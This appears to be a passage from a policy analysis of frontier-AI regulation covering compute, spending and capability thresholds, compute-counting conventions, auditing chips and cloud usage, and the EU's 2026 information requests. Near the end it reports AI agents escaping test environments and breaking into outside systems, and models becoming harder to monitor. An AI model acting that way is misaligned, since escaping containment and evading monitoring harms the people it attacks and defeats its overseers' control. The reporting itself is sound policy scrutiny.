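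One of their arguments is that companies near a compute threshold have a reason to undercount their compute. Regulators will know this and may audit how those companies train their models, which could cost both sides a lot without making anyone safer. This is a good argument against auditing compute only to decide who is covered. It is weaker against a regime that would audit how developers use their compute anyway, because the auditor would be reading the same logs.

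A company could try to stay under a spending threshold by splitting its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that so few companies are at the frontier that this would be obvious. Deciding which spending counts is harder. Their sample definition depends on whether the "express or foreseeable aim" of the work is a model with broad abilities, so a company could describe some of its research as product engineering, and an official would have to judge whether that was true.

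The main objection to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal is that a small or foreign developer with a dangerous model may escape regulation. They concede a version of this themselves, saying that regulating the largest companies may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to many developers well behind the frontier. They argue that it would still be necessary, because the most advanced systems would have risks of their own, but they admit they have no very good answer for the other developers.

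A general compute threshold can miss dangerous models built by small companies. The efficiency gains that let a small company afford to train such a model also bring its training compute below the threshold. Some dangerous models were small to begin with. The Institute for Law & AI describes MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that people repurposed to search for toxic molecules, and which found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a separate threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A separate threshold like this seems a better remedy than lowering the general one for everyone.

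A foreign developer could escape a spending threshold because the regulator can't see its accounts. It may also spend less on the same research team if engineers in its country earn less. Its training compute would be just as hard to confirm from abroad, but the regulator can at least test its model if it is on the market.

### Measured capability

A capability threshold covers any model that performs above a set level. *Legal Considerations* describes an early version of SB 1047 that covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as well as any model trained with enough compute to match what a 10²⁶-operation model could do on common benchmarks in 2024. The drafters added the second test so that the law would still cover equally capable models as methods became more efficient. A threshold based only on performance can cover a distilled model no matter how little it cost or where it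 was trained.

One drawback of a threshold based on capabilities is that nobody can test a model before it exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that capabilities are hardest to establish during training, when some of the dangerous properties are likely to arise. They also warn that if discovering a dangerous capability brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look for it.

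A company could also lower a reasoning model's score by testing it with very little thinking time. Someone therefore has to choose the tests, who runs them, the pass mark and the amount of inference compute. Developers can dispute each of these choices, and officials have far more discretion than they do with a compute or revenue figure.

### Designation by an official

The EU uses designation alongside its compute threshold. According to *Legal Considerations*, reaching 10²⁵ FLOP is enough for a model to count as a systemic risk, but the Commission can also designate a model below that line. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, based on criteria such as the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. Article 52, as published at artificialintelligenceact.eu, also lets the Commission designate a model that presents systemic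 risks if it learns of one that nobody reported to it.

Designation by an official can cover a model that was trained with little compute but turns out to be unexpectedly capable, and a developer can't avoid it by rearranging its training. However, the developer can still lobby the official, and the official can't designate a model he or she has never heard of.

This option leaves the most discretion of the five, so the limits on it matter. The AI Act, in the copy published by DATUREX, a data-protection firm, lets a provider request reassessment no earlier than six months after a designation. The Commission must also publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it current. The list may be the better protection, because a competitor can read it and ask why a similar model is missing. By contrast, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) claims that the US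 administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". If this is right, a developer cannot check whether officials hold its rivals to the same standard.

### Four developers, seven rules

Suppose a regulator is considering four developers. Its capability test is whether a model can carry out a complete cyberattack on a practice network.

| | Aldous | Brack | Cress | Dorn |
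|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of its largest model | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by distillation | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Annual revenue | $2 billion | $300 million | $40 million | $100 million |
| Annual spending on AI research | $1.2 billion | $1.5 billion | $60 million | $700 million |
| Completes the practice attack | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Release | Paid service | Paid service | Paid service | Open weights |

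The rules would cover them as follows.

| Rule | Aldous | Brack | Cress | Dorn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| More than 10²⁶ FLOP | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Revenue above $500 million | Yes | No | No | No |
| Both 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million | No | No | No | No |
| Research spending above $1 billion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Passes the capability test | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
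| Designation | If chosen | If chosen | If chosen | If chosen |

Every developer except Cress falls under either the 10²⁶ rule or the revenue rule but not both, and Cress falls under neither. The states require both conditions for their heaviest duties, so those duties apply to none of the four developers. Requiring either condition would cover three. SB 1047 also changed from requiring either of two conditions to requiring both. Its early version included a capability test as an alternative to the compute threshold, which widened the bill. The final version replaced that test with a requirement that training also cost more than $100 million, which narrowed the bill.

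The spending rule and the capability rule agree only about Brack. Aldous would object to the spending rule because its model failed the attack test. The regulator could answer that a company spending $1.2 billion a year on research will soon have another model.

None of these thresholds depends on whether a developer publishes its weights, although Dorn's revenue is low partly because it gives its model away. Dorn would still face the EU's heavier duties. The EU relaxes some documentation duties for open-source models, but Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report, explains that this relief doesn't extend to models classed as systemic risks.

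The people who modify Dorn's model are harder to cover. Ansari reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, which for Dorn's model would be under 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The final version of SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned model as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP or more, which is at least fifteen times as much.

Cress comes into scope only through the capability test or an official's decision. But it has little compute to audit, and an evaluation audit would reveal much more about it than a compute-use audit. A regime could therefore use a different threshold for each audit. Total yearly compute, or spending on compute, could trigger the compute-use audit, and capability could trigger the evaluation audit. There would be two boundaries to argue about instead of one, but each would fit what its auditors check.

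### Who may move the line

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. Epoch AI found that developers had trained only two models with more than 10²³ FLOP in 2020, but released over 40 in 2023.

Whether to raise or lower the threshold over time depends on its purpose. Suppose legislators set it at 10²⁵ FLOP. If they want it to stay near the frontier, and the largest training runs grow 4.6-fold a year as in Epoch's median scenario, they should raise it to about 2 × 10²⁶ after two years. If they want it to keep covering the same level of capability, and methods become three times as efficient each year, they should lower it to about 10²⁴ over the same period. These two figures are almost 200 times apart, and an agency could defend either as an update. A statute that lets an agency revise the threshold should therefore state the threshold's purpose.

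The European Commission may raise or lower its threshold through delegated acts, which are rules it makes under powers granted by the AI Act. SB 1047 would have let a state agency set the compute figures from 2027, but it fixed the $100 million cost floor in the statute, so only the legislature could change it. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes. *Legal Considerations* finds that agencies can act faster than legislatures and often have more expertise, but that litigants have more grounds to challenge an agency's definition than a statute's.

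The timing of a change to the threshold can do a lot of damage, whoever has the power to make it. There are so few developers at the frontier that almost any change will affect a company people can name. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, and everyone knows that Brack's new model used twice that. If the regulator raises the threshold to 3 × 10²⁶ a month later, Brack escapes and its competitors will suspect a favour. If the regulator instead lowers it to 2.5 × 10²⁵, the change brings in Aldous, which will suspect that somebody wanted it covered. The regulator may have excellent technical reasons in either case, but outsiders can't distinguish a change made for those reasons from one made to help or hurt a particular company.

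The EU's early notices are useful for safety, but they make this problem a little worse because the Commission learns which providers are about to cross the threshold while it still has the power to move that threshold.

Automatic indexing avoids much of the suspicion of favoritism by fixing a formula before anyone knows whom it will help. One such formula covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that this would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a plausible range of 6 to 35, which a regulator could use to plan its staffing.

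Indexing the threshold to the largest training run requires a reliable figure for that run's compute, which the developer usually keeps private and no outsider verifies. It also lets one company's decisions change the duties of others. If the largest run grew from 10²⁷ to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would rise from 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶, and Brack and Dorn would drop out of scope although their models were just as capable as before. The formula suits a regime meant to monitor the frontier but is a bad fit for one meant to contain a particular danger. A spending threshold is easier to index, because it could follow official inflation figures that no AI developer controls. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect it to need less frequent revision, since the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models.

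Discretionary revision allows officials to respond to developments that a formula doesn't account for, such as a new training method that makes small models dangerous. Its weakness is that officials choose both the threshold and when to change it. A regime could combine discretion with a formula by applying the formula by default and allowing officials to depart from it only on fixed review dates, with published reasons, and only for training runs that begin after the announcement. These limits would delay the effect of a revision. A developer that started a run the day before the announcement would keep the old threshold for that model, and if the model turned out to be dangerous, the regulator would have to designate it individually.

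## Counting compute by one standard

A compute threshold treats developers evenly only if they all count operations the same way. Several counting methods are in use, and the same training run can fall above 10²⁶ FLOP under one method and below it under another.

### From the model or from the hardware

A developer can calculate the compute of a training run from the design of the model. The calculation needs the number of parameters in the model and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. In a dense model, which uses every parameter on every token, processing a token takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This gives the formula:

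training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a dense model with 500 billion parameters on 20.7 trillion tokens would take about 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the formula should include only those parameters. An auditor who used the full parameter count could overstate the compute several times over.

The other method starts from the chips:

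training compute ≈ chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

Suppose the developer trains this model for 90 days on 20,000 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and the chips achieve 40% of their rated speed (40% utilisation). That also comes to about 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The two results match because the 40% counts each operation only once. In practice, chips repeat some operations. Training produces intermediate results that the chips need again later, and storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often delete some and recalculate them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes model FLOP utilisation, which counts only unique operations, from hardware FLOP utilisation, which also counts the repeated ones.

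Recalculating every intermediate result once adds about two operations to the six in the formula, an increase of about a third. Chips also redo work after a crash, when a run restarts from its last saved copy. If the two kinds of repetition together raise utilisation from 40% to 60%, the hardware count rises to 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the same model.

Neither count is easy to check from outside. Developers often keep the number of parameters and tokens secret. Invoices and logs record how many chips ran and for how long, but the developer usually has to supply the utilisation figure. A regulator could ask for both counts. If the hardware count were three times the model count, repetition would be unlikely to explain the difference, and the auditor should ask what else the chips were doing.

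### What the conventions include

The Frontier Model Forum recommends a fairly narrow count of compute. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Stephen Casper and two co-authors reply that several of the Forum's exclusions would be loopholes.

| Item | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculated intermediate results | Leave out | Count |
| Failed or discarded versions | Leave out | Count |
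| Synthetic data | No explicit rule | Count |
| Teacher model in distillation | No explicit rule, but probably leave out | Count |
| Number formats | Count every operation equally | No rule |
| Later work on someone else's open model | No explicit rule | Leave to regulators |
| Work that only reduces risks to society | No exemption | Leave out, with a justification |
| Approximations | Valid if they change the total by less than 5% | Valid where exact figures are impractical |

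Synthetic data here means training data that another model generated. The Forum's position on teacher models is inferred from its rule that compute for separately trained models is counted together only if the developer also trains them jointly. A chat model and a safety filter that were never trained jointly would therefore have separate counts, even if customers always use them together.

Recital 111 of the EU AI Act includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, as well as pre-training, in a model's cumulative training compute. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. For an original that took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a third is about 6.7 × 10²⁵. A company could use several times the EU's own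 10²⁵ FLOP threshold to modify such a model and still stay below one third.

The Frontier Model Forum has the better argument about recalculation. The extra operations save memory and do not make the model more capable. If they counted toward the total, two developers could train identical models, and the one whose chips had less memory would report more compute. That would penalise developers with older or cheaper hardware for no safety reason.

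Casper and colleagues are more convincing on distillation and synthetic data, because a narrow count leaves out work that gives the finished model some of its ability. They cite DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct development costs of less than $6 million. That figure excluded the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, the more powerful model from which V3 had partly learned.

Whether to count failed runs is harder to decide. The Forum would leave them out because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. Casper and colleagues answer that developers often train several versions and keep the best, so the rejected versions were part of the process. A count can leave out failed runs if it is meant to indicate one model's capability, but it should include them if it is meant to show the scale of a developer's activity.

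The broad convention is also uneven in some ways. Casper and colleagues exempt open models and datasets that a developer gets from others for free, because it is often impossible to find out how much compute went into them and anyone can use them anyway. But a developer that downloads a free teacher model would add nothing to its count, while a competitor that trained an equally good teacher would add all the compute used to train it. To stop a developer from publishing a half-finished model and then treating it as free, Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators still count anything the same developer released in the previous six months or so.

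Casper and colleagues would also exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing child abuse material from training data or teaching a model to refuse criminal requests. Otherwise, a developer near the threshold would have a reason to do less of it. But the exemption also gives that developer a reason to label other work as safety work. They would require a justification that an auditor can examine, so the auditor would have to judge what the work was for.

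Assuming the wrong number format can make an auditor's count wrong by a factor of two. Chips can calculate with 16-bit numbers or with less precise 8-bit ones, and many are about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. The Forum counts an operation as one operation in either format, so an auditor who uses the hardware formula must know which format the run used. If the 20,000 chips had used 8-bit numbers at a peak of 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, again at 40% utilisation, the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An auditor who assumed the 16-bit speed would report half of that.

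### One training run, five totals

Suppose the developer in the example also used 10²⁵ FLOP to generate synthetic data for the model.

| What the developer counts | Total FLOP | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|
| Each operation in the final run, once | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | No |
| The same, plus recalculated intermediate results | 8.3 × 10²⁵ | No |
| The same, plus work repeated after crashes | 9.3 × 10²⁵ | No |
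| The same, plus synthetic data | 1.03 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Chip-days multiplied by peak speed, ignoring utilisation | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

The method in the last row is crude, but the Frontier Model Forum accepts it as valid for a first estimate. Whether the run is in scope therefore depends only on the counting convention. The state laws that use the 10²⁶ threshold do not settle whether the total includes repeated operations or synthetic data.

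The Forum's 5% allowance gives the developer another way to stay below the threshold. If a regulator counted everything in the fourth row but allowed approximations of just under 5%, the developer could legitimately report 9.8 × 10²⁵. A tolerance is reasonable for a run far from the threshold, but for a run within 5% of it, the regulator could require an exact count or treat the model as covered.

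Casper and colleagues propose itemised reports, which would help more than choosing one convention and leaving out whatever it excludes. A developer would list the final run, repeated operations, discarded versions, synthetic data, teacher models and safety work on separate lines, and the law would specify which lines count toward the threshold. An auditor could then recalculate any developer's total under the same rule, and a legislature considering a different rule could see whom it would affect. The drawback is that developers would have to keep more records, including records of failed experiments that a small company might otherwise never document.

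Casper and colleagues also want standard-setters to revise the counting rules regularly, perhaps every three or six months. AI methods change that quickly, but a new counting rule can bring a particular company into scope as easily as a new threshold can, so the safeguards against suspicious timing should apply to both.

### Accounting for all of a developer's chips

An itemised report covers the runs a developer admits to. To find out whether there are others, an auditor has to start from the chips. Compute accounting compares what a developer's chips could have delivered with the uses it has declared. It has five steps:

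1. *Inventory.* The auditor lists the chips the developer owns or rents and checks a sample on site. Serial numbers alone are not enough. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe an indictment in which prosecutors allege that smugglers put serial-number stickers on non-working replica servers to fool inspectors. They recommend checking that the equipment actually runs.
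2. *Capacity.* The auditor multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed and the time they were available. For 100,000 chips rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a year's capacity is about 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.
3. *Declared jobs.* The developer supplies a register of what the chips did and how many chip-hours each job took.
4. *Sampled checks.* The auditor picks parts of the register at random and tests them, for instance by re-running a short stretch of training from a saved copy and comparing the results.
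5. *Remainder.* The auditor subtracts the verified uses from the total and asks whether the rest is large enough to hide something important.

In the last step, the data centre should be able to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation, but it does not have to explain every chip-hour (Scher and Thiergart, 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*).

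The main difficulty is utilisation, which Baker and colleagues say can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, hardware and software. Busy chips might therefore have done far more or less computation than the developer declares. They describe three ways to handle this, all of which can raise suspicion about an honest developer.

An auditor could assume that every declared job ran efficiently and calculate how many chip-hours it should have needed. The 90-day run used 43.2 million chip-hours. At 50% utilisation, which Baker and colleagues describe as commonly achieved in training, the same work would have taken only 34.6 million. The auditor would find 20% of the chip-hours unexplained, even though the developer had hidden nothing and its software was only a little slow. A company with a large team of performance engineers would pass more easily than one without. Baker and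 colleagues suggest helping developers reach the assumed efficiency, but some developers would then receive technical help that their competitors had paid to develop.

Another method is to estimate the operations from physical measurements such as power use. Power use also depends on the number format, the movement of data, the chip's clock speed and the temperature. Baker and colleagues note that when Meta trained its Llama 3 model, throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day. Repeated operations are a bigger problem. If the auditor measured 9.3 × 10²⁵ operations and the developer declared 6.2 × 10²⁵ unique ones, a third of the measured operations would be missing from the declaration. The regime could set a permitted ratio between the two figures. It could also prohibit repetition, but that would make training substantially less efficient.

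The auditor could also compare the pattern of power use or data traffic over time with the pattern the declared job should produce. This avoids converting power into operations. However, a developer might be able to compress a job into fewer chip-hours while preserving its pattern, then use the saved time for something else. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to find out how practical this would be.

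Sampling has firmer mathematics behind it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives the probability that *k* random checks will find at least one false record as 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is the fraction of records that are false. With 3,200 checks, an auditor has a 96% chance of catching a developer that has falsified 0.1% of its records. This probability doesn't depend on the total number of records, so an auditor needs no more checks to detect a given percentage of false records at a large developer than at a small one.

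Auditing a sample of records only works if a check reliably exposes a false record. It would also be better to sample chip-hours at random than jobs, because a random sample of jobs could easily miss one huge, falsely recorded job among thousands of small, accurately recorded ones. Sampling can't reveal chips that are missing from the inventory.

### Why a 5% tolerance favours large developers

Measurements are imperfect, so a regulator has to tolerate some unexplained compute. Suppose it allows every developer 5%. At 40% utilisation, this uniform allowance has the following uneven result.

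| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, each at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Compute in a year | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Unexplained 5% | 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The large developer could hide the entire 90-day training run from the earlier example in its 5% allowance. That allowance equals all the computation the small developer's chips performed in a year. The small developer could hide only about a third of a run at the EU's 10²⁵ threshold.

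A fixed allowance in FLOP would give both developers the same room to hide a model. If it were 3 × 10²⁴, the small developer could still leave 5% of its compute unaccounted for, but the large one could leave only 0.25%. Auditors of the large developer would then need about 1,200 sampled checks, instead of 59, for a 95% chance of finding that much false reporting. That is practical if software can do most of the checking. Measuring 100,000 chips to within 0.25% would be much harder, since their throughput ordinarily varies by more than that.

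One compromise is to allow 5% or a fixed amount such as 10²⁵ FLOP, whichever is smaller. The large developer's allowance would then be 0.8%. It could fairly object that it would bear a higher cost per chip than the small developer, but it is also the one with enough spare capacity to train a frontier model unnoticed. The auditor should also carry the remainder forward from year to year. Otherwise a developer could train one undeclared model across two audit periods and stay within the allowance in both.

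### Auditing what cloud providers supply

When developers rent their chips, the cloud provider already holds much of the evidence. Avellar and Grunewald propose "compute provisioning audits", which would establish how much compute each provider supplied to each customer. They designed these audits for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, in case it limits how much compute foreign cloud companies may sell to certain customers. As of July 2026, US export rules did not directly regulate cloud access, although BIS could impose such limits as a condition of a chip export licence.

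The provider would collect its allocation logs and billing records for each customer, along with any measurements it has of utilisation or power use. It would then use the hardware formula to calculate the FLOP for each of the customer's jobs, add them up, and compare the total with the chip-hours billed. It would report the totals to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald suggest limiting the intrusion by covering only customers in high-risk jurisdictions who exceed a certain number of chip-hours per quarter.

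The billing records are a good starting point, as Heim and colleagues consider them highly difficult or impossible for customers to alter. Utilisation is again less certain. Avellar and Grunewald would let providers use a default figure when they can't measure it. A default of 40% would double the apparent compute of a customer whose software achieved 20%, while another provider with better instruments might give the same customer an accurate total. Reports should therefore include chip-hours as well as FLOP, and show whether the provider measured or assumed utilisation.

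Customers can also split a training run among providers. Suppose a developer rents 20,000 of the example's chips for 58 days from each of three providers in turn, moving the partly trained model from one to the next. Each provider supplies about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well under 10²⁶, but the full training run uses 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Heim and colleagues recommend recording the rate of computing as well as the total. Each of the three providers could then see that the customer had enough chips to cross the threshold within five months, even though it left after two. Recording the rate would not help if the customer used many small clusters at once. Avellar and Grunewald therefore think the audits would probably need a platform for providers to share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

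Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out chips and also develop models, so other developers would have good reason to object if a shared platform let all three see their compute use. Providers could instead send their figures to an auditor or agency that combines them and keeps them confidential. That body would also need to know who ultimately owns each customer, because a developer could rent through several subsidiaries.

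The reporting threshold also has to be low. If providers reported only customers above 10²⁶ FLOP, the three smaller amounts in the example would go unreported and nobody could add them up. A lower threshold means collecting data on many more companies that have done nothing unusual.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

Counting compute also makes it possible to regulate how a developer divides it. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, offers a tentative plan for slowing the most advanced work. Under one option, frontier companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute for inference for outside customers. At least 25% would go to safety research that they publish or to outside safety nonprofits, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The safety minimum would start at about 5% and rise once the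 rules seemed to work.

These would be large changes. At Anthropic, for example, paying customers accounted for at most 27% of compute spending in the first half of 2026, although the external share might be higher if free users are included.

Auditors would work inside the companies with extensive access to their systems. For the 70%, they would check that the inference was for outside customers and that the company was not training on customers' data or on AI-generated data it had bought. Otherwise, a company could pay a friendly customer to generate training data with its model and send the data back, and count the work as external inference.

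The 25% is harder to audit because much safety research also makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project would therefore have auditors check whether the work is published instead of what it is for. Companies would publish the results of everything they ran on this compute, along with all the code except approved exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors for further redactions, but the auditors would still have the complete records. A company that used the compute to improve its models would then pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

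Requiring publication avoids most of the classification problem, because an auditor can more easily check whether something is public than what it was for. But it may lead companies to do less useful safety research. A company that has to publish its experiments may keep its best production methods out of them, and others may then learn little about its real models from the results. Auditors would still have to decide which details are too sensitive to publish and whether the company was hiding a capability advance among them. The AI Futures Project offers an alternative in which auditors verify that the work is safety research and estimate how much it would help the company's models, but this requires the judgment that publication was meant to avoid.

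The proposal sets these minimums as shares of compute, but whether a company meets them can depend on the unit. Suppose a company uses 70% of its chip-hours for external inference at 20% utilisation and 30% for training at 40%. It meets the 70% minimum in chip-hours, but external inference makes up only 54% of its FLOP. Chip-hours seem the better unit because they are easier to check and do not penalise a company for the inherent inefficiency of serving customers quickly.

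The same percentage shares also affect large and small companies differently. With 100,000 of the example's chips, the remaining 5% would be 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year, enough for the 90-day run. With 5,000 chips, it would be 3 × 10²⁴, far too little to catch up. A start-up without a product would have no customers to use the 70% and might have to leave most of its chips idle. The AI Futures Project argues that compute minimums would be harder for a government to misuse than judgments about risk, but they could still favour companies that are already large.

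### Which checks are ready

An auditor could start today with cloud providers' existing records, and electricity meters can help confirm how many hours the chips were active. Scher and Thiergart consider physical inspections of data centres possible immediately. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to implement. Large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees who might notice a false declaration, but how well these programmes would work is uncertain, because it depends on how many people know about the falsehood and how loyal they are.

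Provisioning audits are slightly further off. Avellar and Grunewald believe governments could introduce them within about a year. They rate the audits as novel and moderately effective, based on their own judgment rather than a test.

Automatic classifiers could already help an auditor choose which jobs to examine, but they should not decide whether a developer has broken a rule. The 95% accuracy in published experiments comes from standardised software on a few types of hardware. A 5% error rate would mean 100 mistakes among 2,000 jobs, and Heim and colleagues point out that even this rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

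Re-running parts of declared jobs also needs more work before auditors can rely on it to catch a determined cheat. Someone has to build a computing cluster that both the auditor and the developer trust with the developer's models and data. Developers might be able to fake the saved copies of a training run, and Baker and colleagues list tests for detecting this as an open research problem. Converting power measurements into reliable FLOP totals is another open problem.

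Devices to monitor a data centre's traffic exist only as designs. Cankaya and colleagues specify one that would record a digital fingerprint of all the data entering and leaving, so that an auditor could later ask for the original data and check it against the fingerprint. They estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would make it difficult to take the results of a secret computing job out of the building, but it would not directly stop the job from running.

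The most ambitious proposal would build the check into the hardware. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe a tamper-proof enclosure containing an AI chip and a second processor that monitors it. Many of these devices together could certify that a model took less than a given number of FLOP to train, without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but several technical problems are still unsolved, and early versions may be less secure.

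A domestic regulator does not need to wait for this hardware, because it can demand records, interview employees and prosecute people who lie, which are all harder when the developer is in another country. But it should not promise more precision than its tools allow. An auditor who has only chip-hours and an assumed utilisation can misestimate an honest developer's compute by 20%, as in the 90-day run. A 5% tolerance is therefore enforceable only if the auditor can also see and test the developer's job logs.

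## Choosing whom to inspect, how often and how deeply

Testing job logs takes inspectors' time, so a regulator with more developers than inspectors has to choose whose logs to test each year. Two developers subject to the same threshold and counting rules can still get very different treatment if the regulator inspects one every year and never inspects the other.

### Four ways to choose

The simplest method is to inspect every developer in scope. No developer can then hope to escape inspection or claim that officials singled it out. But this is also the most expensive method. If the number of developers grows while the budget stays fixed, each inspection has to become shallower, and shallow inspections are most likely to miss violations that someone has deliberately hidden.

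A regulator can also choose developers by lottery. It can then run only as many inspections as its budget allows, and officials can't play favourites as long as outsiders can check the draw. If the regulator draws from the full list every year, a developer inspected last year could be inspected again. A fixed rotation is just as even but easier to exploit, since a developer inspected every third year knows it won't be inspected in the two years between. But a lottery is as likely to pick a company with 5,000 old chips as one that is training the largest model in the world.

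Under risk-based selection, the regulator sends inspectors where a violation seems most likely or would do the most harm. It might consider a developer's total compute, its past violations, or the compute left unexplained in last year's accounts. This makes better use of a small budget if the risk estimates are good. But estimating risk gives officials discretion, and a developer with a low risk score may conclude that it won't be inspected. Early mistakes can also persist, because inspectors find violations where they look, and this year's findings raise the same companies' scores next year.

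The last method is to wait for a trigger, such as an incident, a complaint or an employee's tip. It costs little, and the reason for each inspection is easy to understand. The EU has set up several channels for this. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a business that builds a general-purpose model into its own product can complain about the model's provider, and a well-supported complaint can give the AI Office grounds to open an inquiry.

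However, the number of complaints depends on how many customers and enemies a company has, as well as on what it has done. A developer that uses its models only internally will attract few. If inspections are triggered by a developer's own incident reports, a company can avoid them by not reporting.

### The EU's first requests for information

The European Commission had to make this kind of choice within weeks of gaining its enforcement powers in August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. (Mondaq gives 29 August, but the press had reported the requests by the 26th.) Such a request asks a company to explain its practices in writing and is not an inspection. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes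 it as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

The original news report, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, is based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, and describes two sets of questions.

| | Safety and security | Copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Who received them | Some developers of the most advanced models | More than 30 AI companies |
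| What the Commission asked | How they prevent theft of their models, what access outside evaluators get, how they use outside safety advice, and how they monitor models after release | How they comply with EU copyright rules |
| How it chose the companies | Left out some providers with which it was already in close dialogue | Chose those that had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered informal questions |

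The Commission selected companies for the copyright questions by something close to a rule. According to Euractiv, it chose companies that had either not published a summary or ignored an informal letter. According to Mondaq, it chose companies that had neither published a summary nor taken part in informal dialogues. Outsiders can check whether a company has published a summary, but they can't see whether it ignored a letter.

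The safety questions are harder to assess because Virkkunen did not name the companies that received them or those left out. She told Euractiv that the questions did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with some of them in recent months.

Later accounts don't fully agree with this. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, quotes a spokesman's figure of more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, but does not separate the safety questions from those about training. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, Virkkunen said in November that the August request had gone to all the main AI companies and that all had replied. She may have been speaking loosely, or the companies left out in August may have received requests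 later. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without a published list of recipients.

The uncertainty matters most for OpenAI and Anthropic. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* reported that on 1 September a Commission spokesman said only that the Commission was in close contact with both companies. By October, both were known to have received requests for information, as AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* also dates the Commission's approach to them to October. The Commission may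 therefore have left the two companies with the most serious known incidents out of its August safety questions, or it may have asked them twice.

On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them, and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, even though companies are required to report them. Bloomberg reported in December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January.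 A spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information.

Compute is not among the topics in these accounts. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urge the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about matters such as compute use.

### Whether private dialogue is a good reason

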